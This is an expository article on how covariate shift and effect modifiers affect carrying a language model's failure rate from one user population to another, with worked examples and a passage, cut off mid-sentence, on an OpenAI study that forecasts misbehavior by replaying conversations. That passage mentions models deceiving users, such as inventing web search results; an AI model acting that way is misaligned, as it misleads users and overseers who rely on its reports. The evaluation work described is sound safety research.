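# Effect modifiers and covariate shift in AI failure rates

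## How a failure rate depends on the mix of requests

A language model's failure rate is the share of its replies that go wrong in a way the evaluator has defined in advance, such as code that does not run or a false answer to a factual question. Developers and outside evaluators estimate the rate by running the model on a sample of requests and counting the failures. The result describes the users and settings that supplied the sample, which statisticians call the source population. Usually somebody wants the rate for a different group, called the target population, such as next year's users or the staff of a hospital considering buying the system.

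A model's failure rate can differ between the source and target populations for two reasons. Target users may ask for different things, including more of what the model does badly, or the same request may fail more or less often when they make it. Counting what target users ask for is enough to correct the source rate only if the same request fails equally often in both populations.

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine, where researchers often have trial results from one group of patients and need to make a decision about another. Transport means using results from one population to estimate a quantity in another. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2022) uses "transportability" only when the study population lies at least partly outside the target population, and "generalizability" when it is a subset of the target population.

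### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose an evaluator sorts requests into types, such as coding help and factual lookup. Each type has a share of all requests, and the full set of shares is the request mix. Each type also has a conditional failure probability, meaning the chance of failure given that a request belongs to that type. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all types, of share times conditional failure probability:

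$$R = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of type $k$, $p_k$ is its conditional failure probability, and the shares add up to 1.

Take a model for which coding requests fail 4% of the time and factual lookups 1%. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.) In the source population 20% of requests are coding and the rest are lookups. In the target population 60% are coding. Per thousand requests:

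| | Chance of failure | Source requests | Source failures | Target requests | Target failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 4% | 200 | 8 | 600 | 24 |
| Factual lookup | 1% | 800 | 8 | 400 | 4 |
| All | | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) |

The overall failure rate rises by three quarters, from 1.6% to 2.8%, although no request has become more likely to fail. In both populations, coding requests fail 4% of the time and lookups fail 1% of the time.

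With two types of request, the gap between the populations' failure rates is the change in the coding share times the difference in risk between coding and lookups. Here that is 0.4 × 3 percentage points, or 1.2 points. The gap is zero if both types fail equally often or if the mix stays the same. Whatever the mix, the overall rate stays between 1% and 4%, because it is a weighted average of the two types' rates.

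A developer cannot tell from the overall rates alone which of the two reasons produced a gap. Suppose the target had kept the source's mix, with 20% coding, but its coding requests failed 10% of the time. The overall rate would again be 2.8% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%). Coding itself would then have become riskier for the new users, and the developer would want to find out why.

Real request mixes vary enough to change the overall failure rate noticeably. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sorted a sample of its November 2025 traffic by kind of task. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and 46% of traffic through the programming interface that businesses use. The Claude.ai share had been 40% in March 2025. Teaching and coursework tasks rose from 9% to 15% between January and November. With the November coding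 shares in the example above, and every other request treated as a lookup, the overall failure rate is about 2.0% for the consumer product and 2.4% for the business traffic. A developer who measured the failure rate on one and quoted it for the other would be off by a sixth or more, even if the requests differed in no other way.

The same data also provide some evidence for the other ingredient, a difference in risk between kinds of request. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the exact success rates may be inaccurate. The downward trend is easier to believe because evaluations built to measure long tasks have also found it.

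### Covariate shift

Statisticians call the situation in the worked example covariate shift, which is a change in how common the inputs are while the probability of the outcome given the input stays the same. A covariate is a recorded characteristic of a case, here the type of request, and the outcome is whether the reply failed. Medical researchers often call the mix of inputs "case-mix", as Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, and a request mix is the same idea applied to a chatbot.

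The term "covariate shift" goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He studied the related problem of fitting a statistical model when the observed cases are distributed differently from the whole population, as happens in sample surveys. He showed that if the model has the wrong form, the best approach in large samples is to weight each observation by how common its covariates are in the population relative to the sample, but that the ordinary unweighted fit is best if the form is right.

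The second result means that covariate shift is harmless for fitting a good enough model in large samples. The shift can still distort estimates of how often the fitted model goes wrong, as a simulation in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows. The simulated outcomes follow a smooth curve in a single covariate, with random scatter that grows as the covariate grows. Even a model that had learned the curve exactly would therefore miss by more at high values than at low ones. In a target population with more high values, its average error would be higher, although neither the model nor the relationship between covariate and outcome had changed. An evaluator who quoted the error measured in the source population would be too optimistic, or too pessimistic if the populations were swapped.

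The problem also affects cross-validation, a standard method that holds back part of a dataset, fits a model on the rest and scores it on the part held back. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) point out that under covariate shift, cross-validation no longer gives an unbiased estimate of performance on the new inputs. Every score comes from cases with the old mix, so collecting more of those cases does not remove the bias.

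Covariate shift can be an important change, but it is a change in the inputs rather than in the outcome given the input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives an example that shows the difference. A model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people from the demographic groups whose employment is hard to predict, which would be covariate shift. Or people of the same demographics might be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, so that what the model learned no longer holds. In the first case, suitably weighted West Virginia data can still be useful for Maryland. In the second, somebody may have to collect new data in Maryland or find further characteristics that account for the difference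 between the states.

### Effect modifiers, strict and loose

A variable that accounts for such a difference is often called an "effect modifier", a term from epidemiology, where it has a narrower meaning. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) say that a variable modifies the effect of a treatment on an outcome when the average causal effect differs across the variable's levels. The causal effect compares what would happen to the outcome with the treatment and without it.

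Hernán and Robins use a made-up family of twenty Greek gods, ten female and ten male, who may or may not receive a heart transplant. Among the women, 60% would die if all received a transplant and 40% if none received one. Among the men, 40% would die with a transplant and 60% without. The transplant therefore raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points in women and lowers it by 20 points in men, so sex is an effect modifier. The average effect in the family is zero only because half its members are female. In a group with 60% women, the same transplant would raise the risk of death by 4 points on average. Hernán and Robins conclude that one should speak of an average effect only "in a population with a particular mix of causal effect modifiers".

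In both the transplant example and the worked example of coding and lookups, the average is the sum of each group's share times a value specific to that group. That value is a difference between two risks in the transplant example and a single risk in the coding and lookups example. A model's failure rate on its users involves no treatment or comparison, so strictly speaking there is no effect to modify. "Effect modifier" is still the closest available term for a variable that separates groups of users whose coding requests fail at different rates.

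In the looser sense, an effect modifier is a variable that changes the probability of failure among requests of the same type. The term has this meaning below unless the strict sense is specified.

A variable can be an effect modifier in the loose sense without being one in the strict sense. Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a new one, and coding failures fall from 6% to 4% among beginners and from 3% to 1% among experienced programmers. Experience is an effect modifier in the loose sense, because beginners' coding requests fail more often under either model. In the strict sense, the "treatment" is the switch to the new model, which lowers the failure rate by two percentage points in both groups. Experience therefore does not modify the effect when it is measured as a difference in failure rates, although it does when the effect is measured as a ratio.

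Steingrimsson and colleagues introduced a term close in meaning to the loose sense of "effect modifier". They call a covariate a "prediction error modifier" if a given model's average error varies with it. This definition requires no treatment, and if each reply is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average error is the failure rate. But their term is broader than the loose sense. It includes request type in the worked example, since coding fails four times as often as lookup. The loose sense includes only covariates with which the failure rate still varies when request type is held fixed, because the weighted average already accounts for request type.

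### Variables that change only the mix

Some variables, called mix-only variables, are associated with failure only because they change how common each type of request is, not how often each type fails. A user's country may be one. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's usage study, the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, put coding at over half of all use in India and roughly a third worldwide. In the later edition, Anthropic found that coursework's share of use is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person, while the share for personal use is highest in rich countries.

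Imagine that the source and target populations of the worked example are two countries. Someone who tabulated failures by country would find 1.6% in one and 2.8% in the other, and might well conclude that the model serves the second country worse. Within coding the two countries have the same rate, and within lookups too. Once the evaluator knows the type of a request, the user's country adds nothing to the prediction of whether it will fail. In symbols,

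$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{type}, \text{country}) = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{type})$$

while the share of each type does depend on country. By the broader definition of Steingrimsson and colleagues country would still count as a prediction error modifier, because the average error differs between countries when nothing else is held fixed.

Usage shares show that people in different countries ask for different things, but they don't show whether country is a mix-only variable for a given model. Country could also stand in for something that changes the risk that the same request fails, such as the language in which users write. Hernán and Robins describe this possibility in another version of the transplant example, with a different set of patients. There the transplant raises the risk of death by 30 percentage points among Romans and leaves it unchanged among Greeks. The reason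 might be that Greek hospitals operate better, in which case nationality is a "surrogate" effect modifier and quality of care is the causal one. Better surgery in Rome could then make the difference between the nationalities disappear. The looser sense has the same ambiguity, because a variable can separate requests that fail often from requests that fail rarely without being the reason for the difference.

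A variable can also affect both the mix of requests and the failure rate for a given type of request. One example is how long someone has used Claude. Experienced users choose different tasks, and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that Anthropic found users of six months or more still succeeded more often after it controlled for task type and country.

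An evaluator who wants to apply a chatbot's failure rate to new users usually knows what those users ask for but not yet how often the replies fail. Morrison and colleagues start from this situation, in which the source data contain each case's characteristics and outcome, while the target data contain only the characteristics. If request type were the only thing that mattered, the evaluator in the worked example could combine the failure rates of 4% and 1% from the source with the request shares of 60% and 40% from the target's logs, and arrive at 2.8% without having seen any failures in the target. But the logs could also hold the user's country, language and experience, the length of the conversation, the time of day and much else, and some things that affect failure may not be in the logs at all. The evaluator therefore needs to know which of these variables must be recorded in both populations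 for the calculation to give the right answer.

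## Which variables must be measured to carry a failure rate to new users

To find out which columns of the logs matter, an evaluator can write out the target population's failure rate in full and see which parts of the formula have to come from the source. Take one extra variable, such as the language in which the user writes, and call it $V$. It splits each request type into smaller groups (coding requests in English, coding requests in Spanish and so on), and the target rate is an average over all of those groups:

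$$R_T = \sum_k \sum_v P_T(k)\, P_T(v \mid k)\, p_T(k, v)$$

Here $P_T(k)$ is the share of target requests that belong to type $k$, $P_T(v \mid k)$ is the share of those requests for which $V$ has the value $v$, and $p_T(k, v)$ is the chance that such a request fails. Both shares can be computed from the target's logs. The logs don't record which requests failed, so the chance of failure has to be estimated from the source.

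### Deriving the rule

Using source failures to estimate the target users' failure rate assumes that requests of a given type and value of $V$ fail equally often in both populations, so that $p(k, v)$ can stand for both. The evaluator can't check this assumption because nobody has counted failures among the target users yet. If an unrecorded factor makes Spanish coding requests fail more often among the new users, the estimate will be off, though the error can sometimes be bounded.

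Suppose that $V$ makes no difference to failure among requests of the same type. Then $p(k, v)$ is the same number, $p_k$, for every value of $V$. The shares $P_T(v \mid k)$ add up to 1 within each type, and the formula shrinks to

$$R_T = \sum_k P_T(k)\, p_k$$

$V$ has dropped out. However much more Spanish the new users write, the evaluator needs only the share of each request type.

Now suppose that $V$ does make a difference. An evaluator who ignores it can still compute a failure rate for each type from the source, but that rate is itself an average over the source's mixture of languages. The target's rate for the same type is an average over a different mixture. Subtracting one from the other gives the error from reweighting by type alone:

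$$\text{error} = \sum_k P_T(k) \sum_v \big[ P_T(v \mid k) - P_S(v \mid k) \big]\, p(k, v)$$

where $P_S$ stands for shares in the source. If $V$ has only two values, English and non-English, the inner sum is a simple product. It equals the change in the non-English share within that type, times the gap in failure rates between non-English and English requests of that type. A product is zero if either factor is zero. So the evaluator must measure $V$ only if it both changes the chance of failure among requests of the same type and has a different distribution within types in the two populations. (Errors in different types can also happen to cancel, but nobody should count on that.)

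The condition "within types" is easy to overlook because dashboards usually show overall shares. Suppose that 30% of coding requests and 5% of lookups are non-English in both populations. In the worked example, coding rises from 20% to 60% of requests, so the overall non-English share doubles from 10% to 20%. Reweighting by type still gives the right answer, because each type contains the same mixture of languages in both populations. The overall share can also stay the same while the shares within types change. If the non-English share starts at 10% in both types, then rises to 15% in coding and falls to 2.5% in lookups, the overall share in the target is still 10%, and an evaluator who compared only the totals would miss the change.

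Request type has to pass the same test as any other variable. It does in the worked example, because coding and lookups fail at different rates and their shares change. The evaluator must therefore measure request type in both populations. Leaving it out would bring back the full error of 1.2 points.

### Three cases with language

Three versions of the worked example illustrate the rule. In all three, coding rises from 20% to 60% of requests, and English requests fail 4% of the time for coding and 1% for lookups. The non-English share is the same in coding requests as in lookups.

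| | Non-English share, source and target | Non-English failure rate, coding and lookup | Source rate | Source reweighted by type | True target rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 10%, 50% | 4%, 1% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Case B | 10%, 50% | 8%, 2% | 1.76% | 3.08% | 4.2% |
| Case C | 10%, 10% | 8%, 2% | 1.76% | 3.08% | 3.08% |

In case A, the target users write in other languages five times as often, but language does not affect failure. Reweighting by type gives the correct rate, 2.8%.

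In case B, non-English requests fail twice as often as English ones. The source's coding failure rate is then 4.4% (nine tenths at 4% and one tenth at 8%), and its lookup failure rate is 1.1%. Weighting these by the target's task mix gives 0.6 × 4.4% + 0.4 × 1.1%, or 3.08%. But half of the target's requests are non-English, so its coding requests fail 6% of the time and its lookups 1.5%. The true rate is therefore 4.2%, and the estimate misses more than a quarter of the failures. The evaluator could not detect the mistake from the arithmetic, because the estimate has moved a long way from the source rate and in the right direction.

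Measuring language as well as request type corrects the estimate. The target's requests are 30% English coding, 30% non-English coding, 20% English lookups and 20% non-English lookups. The source failure rates for these groups are 4%, 8%, 1% and 2%, so the weighted average is 4.2%. Language can't replace request type, though. Reweighting case B by language alone gives 2.4%, which is a worse estimate than reweighting by type alone gives.

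Case C keeps the higher failure rate for non-English requests but leaves their share at 10%. The source's coding rate of 4.4% already reflects the right share of non-English requests, so 3.08% is correct. Language is an effect modifier here, as in case B, but the evaluator can ignore it. Evaluators need data to determine which of the three cases describes a given model and pair of populations, and there is evidence that some real variables do change how often the same request fails.

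### When the logs hold only a stand-in

The cases above assume that the logs record the variable that affects the failure rate. Often the logs record only a variable correlated with it, and then it matters why the recorded variable differs between the populations.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain this with a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles and want to use in New York. The two cities differ in language proficiency, which doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome but is correlated with age, which does matter and which researchers did not record in either city. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies in New York without adjustment. If the cities differ in age, the unadjusted result may be wrong for New York. Without data on age, researchers can't tell which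 explanation is correct.

A chatbot's logs could cause the same problem. Suppose the failure rates are those of case B, but the logs record only the language of the app's menus. In the source, 8% of requests come from people with non-English menus, all of whom also write in a language other than English. Another 2% are non-English requests from people who kept the English menus. In the target, the share with non-English menus is 40%. Reweighting by type and menu language gives an estimated failure rate of about 3.96%, whatever caused the rise in non-English menus.

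Half of the target's requests may really be non-English, with a fifth of those coming from people who kept English menus, as in the source. The true rate is then 4.2%, and adjusting for the menu setting has corrected most of the error. Alternatively, the company may have changed the app so that its menus copy the phone's settings, while people write in the same languages as before. The true rate is then 3.08%, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the menus. The shares in the logs are identical in both cases, so someone has to know about the change to the app to tell them apart.

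Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing the assumed causes and effects as a "selection diagram", with an extra arrow into each variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. If no such arrow points to the outcome, then given its causes in the diagram, the outcome arises in the same way in both populations. To draw the diagram, the evaluator has to write down assumptions such as "people choose their menu language in the same way in both populations", which somebody at the company can then dispute, though the diagram doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

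### Rates need more variables than differences

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the rule for medical trials. To carry the outcome rate of a treated or untreated group to a new population, researchers need every variable that predicts the outcome and has a different distribution there. To carry the risk difference, which is the rate with treatment minus the rate without it, they need only the variables that change that difference and have a different distribution there.

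In their simulation, six variables predict the outcome, and the first, second and fifth also change the effect of treatment. The first four are distributed differently in the two populations, so estimating the outcome rates requires all four. Estimating the risk difference requires only the first two. The fifth changes the effect but has the same distribution in both populations, so it does not need to be measured, like language in case C.

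A model's failure rate is an outcome rate, so the longer list applies to it. The shorter list is enough when a developer wants to carry over a comparison between two models. In the earlier example of a developer replacing an old model, coding failures fell from 6% to 4% among beginners and from 3% to 1% among experienced programmers. Suppose that beginners send half of the source's coding requests and 80% of the target's. The new model's failure rate on coding is then 2.5% in the source and 3.4% in the target, but its improvement over the old model is two points in both. The developer can therefore predict the improvement for the new users without knowing how experienced they are, but can't predict the failure rate without that information.

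*Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical Finnish trial of a program to prevent cognitive decline, whose results somebody wants to apply in the United States. High blood pressure and a gene variant both raise the risk of decline, but only blood pressure changes how much the program helps. Adjusting for both variables gives the correct American risks, 68.0% with standard care and 55.9% with the program. Adjusting for blood pressure alone gives 63.2% and 51.1%. Both risks are 4.8 percentage points too low, but the difference between them is still correct at 12.1 points.

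Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects*, reach the parallel rule by studying estimation. Of the recorded variables, only those that both modify the treatment effect and differ between the populations have to be available in the target. This is useful in practice because the source is often a study with a long questionnaire and the target a population researchers know very little about.

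The shorter list can grow to match the longer one, as Colnet and colleagues show with Russian roulette. The game kills one player in six, but over a month some players would have died of other causes anyway, so the risk it adds is one sixth of a player's chance of surviving the month without it. Anything that predicts death from other causes therefore changes the added risk and belongs on the shorter list. The software equivalent would be a bug that ruins one reply in six at random. It would add 16 percentage points to a 4% failure rate and 16.5 to a 1% rate, so the complication hardly matters at the low failure rates of the worked example.

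A diagram alone also cannot identify the shorter list. An arrow from a variable to the outcome shows that the variable influences the outcome, but not whether it changes the difference between two treatments. *Transporting* notes this limitation and gives the same rule for risk differences. Comparisons on other scales may need still more variables. According to *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, whose principles the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed, carrying over an odds ratio can require variables that are not strictly effect modifiers.

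### What it costs to adjust for a variable that does not matter

Leaving out a variable can give a wrong answer, but adjusting for everything in the logs makes the estimate noisier, sometimes much noisier. In case A, language has no bearing on failure. If an evaluator reweights by language anyway, each non-English request gets a weight of 5 (the target share of 50% divided by the source share of 10%) and each English request gets a weight of 0.56. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends heavily on the non-English tenth of the sample.

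Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. As a fraction of the sample, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_v P_T(v)^2 / P_S(v)} = \frac{1}{0.5^2/0.1 + 0.5^2/0.9} \approx 0.36$$

Weighting by language as well as type therefore cuts the effective sample to 36% of its size under weighting by type alone. With 10,000 source requests, the 95% margin of error around the estimate of 2.8% grows from about 0.5 percentage points to about 0.9. About 200 of those requests would be non-English coding requests, and they would carry 30% of the total weight.

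Simulations confirm the pattern for treatment effects. In *Variable selection when estimating effects in external target populations*, Webster-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2024) simulated variables with every combination of three properties: whether the variable differs between the trial and the target, whether it is associated with the outcome, and whether it modifies the risk difference. They then carried the risk difference over to the target, both by modeling the outcome and by weighting. Adding variables that differed between the populations but didn't modify the risk difference made the estimates less precise, whether or not those variables were associated with the outcome. When the analysis omitted a modifier it needed, adding irrelevant variables didn't increase the resulting bias.

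Mehrotra and colleagues disagree with part of this. In their simulations, with 5,000 datasets for each setup, the least accurate of the valid estimates always came from adding a variable that differed between the populations but had no influence on the outcome, which is consistent with the other study. But they also found that adding causes of the outcome improved precision, even if those causes didn't modify the effect, and they advise including as many as possible. Webster-Clark and colleagues warn that including everything associated with the outcome can make the estimate needlessly imprecise.

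The difference may depend on how much of the outcome a variable explains. In the simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, the causes accounted for most of the variation in a continuous outcome, so including them in a regression left much less noise. A language model's failures are yes-or-no events and usually rare, and knowing the language of a request removes almost none of the uncertainty about whether the reply will fail. In case C, where language predicts failure but its share doesn't change, adjusting for language would reduce the variance of the estimate by about a third of one percent. The dispute therefore has little practical importance for a failure rate. A variable that predicts failure and changes its distribution within types has to be included, because leaving it out causes bias. Both studies agree that including a variable that changes its distribution without predicting failure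 only adds noise.

Rudolph and colleagues' analysis of Moving to Opportunity shows how much noise a real dataset can add. The trial offered rent vouchers to families in public housing in five American cities. The analysts used the New York results to predict how moving with a voucher would affect adolescents' behavioral problems in Los Angeles, then compared the prediction with the actual Los Angeles results, which showed an effect close to zero. Adjusting for all the recorded characteristics of families and neighborhoods gave a 95% interval from −0.102 to 0.161. The analysts then classed five variables as modifiers, two of which (disability in the household and whether a parent had finished high school) also differed between the cities. Selecting variables this way narrowed the interval to between −0.040 and 0.029, roughly a quarter of the width. All the intervals included the Los Angeles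 result, but only the narrow ones would have been much use to someone planning a voucher scheme.

Rudolph and colleagues had to choose the two variables, and a wrong choice would have produced a precise but wrong estimate. They therefore also tried a method that doesn't require naming the modifiers. It uses all the variables to predict the size of the effect for each person, then reweights by that prediction alone. Its interval, from −0.039 to 0.036, was nearly as narrow. An evaluator could similarly predict each request's chance of failure from everything in the logs and reweight by the prediction. This works only if the prediction is good and the target's logs contain every variable used to make it.

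Using fewer variables can make an estimate less precise. Rudolph and colleagues built one simulation in which the shorter list roughly doubled the variance in samples of 1,000 and 10,000. There, outcomes varied most among the kinds of people who were rare in the target, and the weights based on the full list happened to give those people less influence. They still expect the shorter list to be more efficient in many settings.

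Whether to adjust for language also depends on sample size, because more data reduces noise but not bias. With a large source sample, the evaluator in case B should adjust for language. With fewer than about 2,250 source requests, the estimate that ignores language has the smaller root-mean-square error, even though it is 1.12 points too low on average. A source sample of that size would contain about 45 non-English coding requests, of which three or four would fail, and those few failures would account for more than half of the adjusted estimate.

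Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that researchers first use the trial's own data to find which characteristics change the result, before collecting data on the new population, and then measure those characteristics there. For a language model, that means studying the recorded failures to find what goes with them, instead of starting from the most visible differences between the two groups of users. Researchers can find such a characteristic only if it varies enough in the original data.

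### Overlap

Every calculation so far has required the source to contain some cases of each kind found in the target, a condition called overlap, or positivity. The effective sample shrinks quickly as one kind becomes rarer in the source. If half of the target's requests are non-English, a source with 10% non-English requests has an effective sample size of 36% of its actual size after weighting by language. This falls to 4% for a source with 1% non-English requests and 0.4% for a source with 0.1%. At 0.4%, 10,000 requests are equivalent to 40.

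The method fails when a group is missing from the source data. The group's weight would be its target share divided by zero, and there would be no requests to apply it to. Collecting more data from the groups already sampled does not help, since even a million English requests contain no information about how often Spanish requests fail.

The danger is that the calculation may still produce a number. If the source in case B had no non-English requests, its failure rates would be 4% for coding and 1% for lookup. Reweighting by type would give 2.8%, but the true rate in the target would still be 4.2%. In the original case B, a careful evaluator could have noticed that non-English requests failed twice as often and looked for the language shares in the target. In this version, the evaluator would have no evidence from the source that language matters.

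Missing request types cause the same problem. Suppose 10% of the target's requests are for tax advice, which nobody in the source asked for, and the remaining 90% would fail at a rate of 2.8%. The overall failure rate is then 2.52% plus a tenth of the failure rate on tax advice. The total is about 2.6% if tax advice fails 1% of the time and about 5.5% if it fails 30% of the time. Software that rescales the known shares to add up to 100% would report 2.8%.

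An evaluator in this position can collect some cases of the missing kind, which is the only option that answers the question. Colnet and colleagues also mention restricting the target to the cases that the source covers. The evaluator would then report a failure rate of 2.8% for nine tenths of the new users' requests, and no rate for the rest. This is a legitimate answer to a narrower question, but it may leave out the requests that raised concern about the new users.

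A statistical model can also extrapolate. In some simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, very little source data fell in the target's range, but the estimates were still right on average because the regression had exactly the right form and could extend the trend. They caution that this isn't guaranteed when the form is wrong. Extending a trend from 20 messages to 30 may be a reasonable risk for a graded variable such as conversation length, but coding, factual lookups and tax advice are separate kinds of task, with no trend to extend from the first two to the third.

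Overlap has to hold for combinations of variables, too. A source may contain many coding requests and many requests in Swahili but no coding requests in Swahili. Ten request types, 20 languages and five levels of experience make 1,000 combinations, and each further variable multiplies that number. Leaving out variables that don't matter therefore makes overlap easier to achieve, as well as improving precision. In the analysis by Rudolph and colleagues, the two populations have to overlap only on the modifiers that differ between them. If a user's country is a mix-only variable, an evaluator can carry a failure rate to a country that supplied no source data, provided the source contains the kinds of request that people there make.

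## The view that matching the request mix is enough

One response to this growing number of combinations is to stop listing variables. On this view, a model's failure rate differs between populations only because they send it different requests, so an evaluator who samples the target users' actual requests has already accounted for their language, experience and every other trait. The view is compatible with case B, in which non-English requests failed twice as often. Language is part of the request, so about half of a random sample of the target's requests would be non-English even if the evaluator never considered language.

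### A fixed model responds only to its context

A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies on the basis of its context. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and anything that tools such as web search have returned. Suppose the model is fixed, meaning that its weights and the settings for choosing words stay the same. Two people who supply the same context then get the same probabilities, whatever their age, country or profession. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post by two OpenAI researchers, describe a model's behavior as "always conditional on the context that elicits it". In symbols, with $h$ for the full context,

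$$\Pr(\text{reply} \mid h, \text{user}) = \Pr(\text{reply} \mid h)$$

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for country as a mix-only variable, with the full context in place of the request type. A user's characteristics can still affect the reply, but only by changing the context. For example, a beginner may paste in code with more mistakes, and a product that stores notes about its users may add those notes to the conversation. Both the mistakes and the notes are part of $h$.

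If the context and the reply together settle whether the reply is a failure, each context has a single conditional failure probability, $p(h)$, which is the same in every population. The target's failure rate is then

$$R_T = \sum_h P_T(h)\, p(h)$$

and only the first factor, the share of each context, can change between populations. This is covariate shift exactly as defined earlier.

An evaluator can't compute this sum context by context, because long conversations rarely repeat, but can estimate it by drawing contexts at random from the target's traffic, running the model once on each and counting the failures. Each kind of context appears in the sample about as often as in the traffic, so the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of $R_T$. With 10,000 contexts and a true rate of 2.8%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, and it doesn't grow with the number of variables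 that affect failure.

An evaluator can give old conversations from the target population to a new model and observe its failures directly, instead of extrapolating from the source population. Medical researchers can't do this because they can't go back to a past patient and give the new treatment under the same conditions. Replaying a random sample of conversations also accounts for variables that nobody recorded. If older users phrase their requests more vaguely and vague requests fail more often, the sample contains the right share of vague requests even though the logs don't include users' ages.

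The evaluator still has to reproduce the whole context, including the tools, and needs traffic from the right population. Next year's requests don't exist yet, so the evaluator has to use this year's instead.

### When the user's circumstances decide what counts as a failure

The argument is about replies, whereas a failure is a judgment about a reply. Imagine two students who type the same question about where a textbook discusses a topic. The model gives both of them a section number from an older edition. The student who owns that edition finds the page, and the student with the newer one does not. Written out, the probability of failure has two factors:

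$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid h, \text{user}) = \sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid h)\, \Pr(\text{failure} \mid y, h, \text{user})$$

where $y$ runs over the possible replies. The fixed-model argument removes the user from the first factor only. The second is also free of the user if failure means something like a false statement about history, which is false whoever reads it. It isn't if failure means that the reply was no use to the person who asked and the reason never appeared in the conversation.

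*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of the second kind. In a two-week pilot, 25 students at an American university used a browser extension to submit 194 usable ChatGPT conversations, each with its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated that the student had not achieved the goal. One student complained of section numbers from an older edition. Another gave 4 out of 5 to a conversation with 16 follow-up messages. Its transcript looked like a success, but the student's note said that about a tenth of the information was wrong. Someone grading only the transcripts could easily have passed both conversations.

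The same pilot suggests how much the request mix can matter when users define failure. Students reported failures in 8 of 25 coding conversations (32%), 21 of 78 requests for information or explanation (27%) and 3 of 26 requests for planning or advice (12%). In a group that sent only coding and planning requests, raising the coding share from 20% to 60% would raise the overall failure rate from about 16% to about 24%.

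The samples are too small to support those exact figures. If coding and planning requests failed equally often, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 25 and 3 of 26 would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had also asked the students to choose conversations worth reflecting on, so Ojewale and colleagues treat the overall failure rate of 23% as a rate among memorable conversations.

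Request type also didn't account for conversation length, which affected the failure rate or at least correlated with it. Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, against 12% for those with a single exchange. The extra length may be a result of failure, since people write again when the first answer is bad. A supporter of the view would reply that this is a reason to sample whole conversations, so that a request that follows two bad answers is sampled together with those answers.

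### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested this approach on its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast before release how often a new model would misbehave. They randomly sampled user messages from conversations with the previous model and kept each conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including the sampled message. The new model then wrote the next reply. A separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior, and the share of replies in each category served as the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

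The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. Eleven of the failure categories were mostly forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The graders judged the conversation and, for deception, the model's hidden reasoning. Whether a response counts as a failure therefore doesn't depend on circumstances that the user left out, and the fixed-model argument relies on this condition.

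The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the main test. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20. The model had been released by then, but no one on the team had looked at the production results, which protected the second set from hindsight. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

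The main result compares how well the simulation and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted whether a category would become more or less common than under the previous model. Challenging Prompts is a collection of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the categories. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the frequency of one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model scored zero on the collection, so the scores gave no basis for predicting a direction.

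This is good evidence for sampling ordinary traffic rather than collecting difficult prompts, at least for large changes. In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which categories will change a lot.

The forecasts of actual rates were usually in the right region. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5 times, so that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. But the first preregistered hypothesis was that the GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat a much simpler method, which assumes that each category stays as common as it was under the previous model. They did not. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly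 worse (p = 0.66). Five categories show how this came about:

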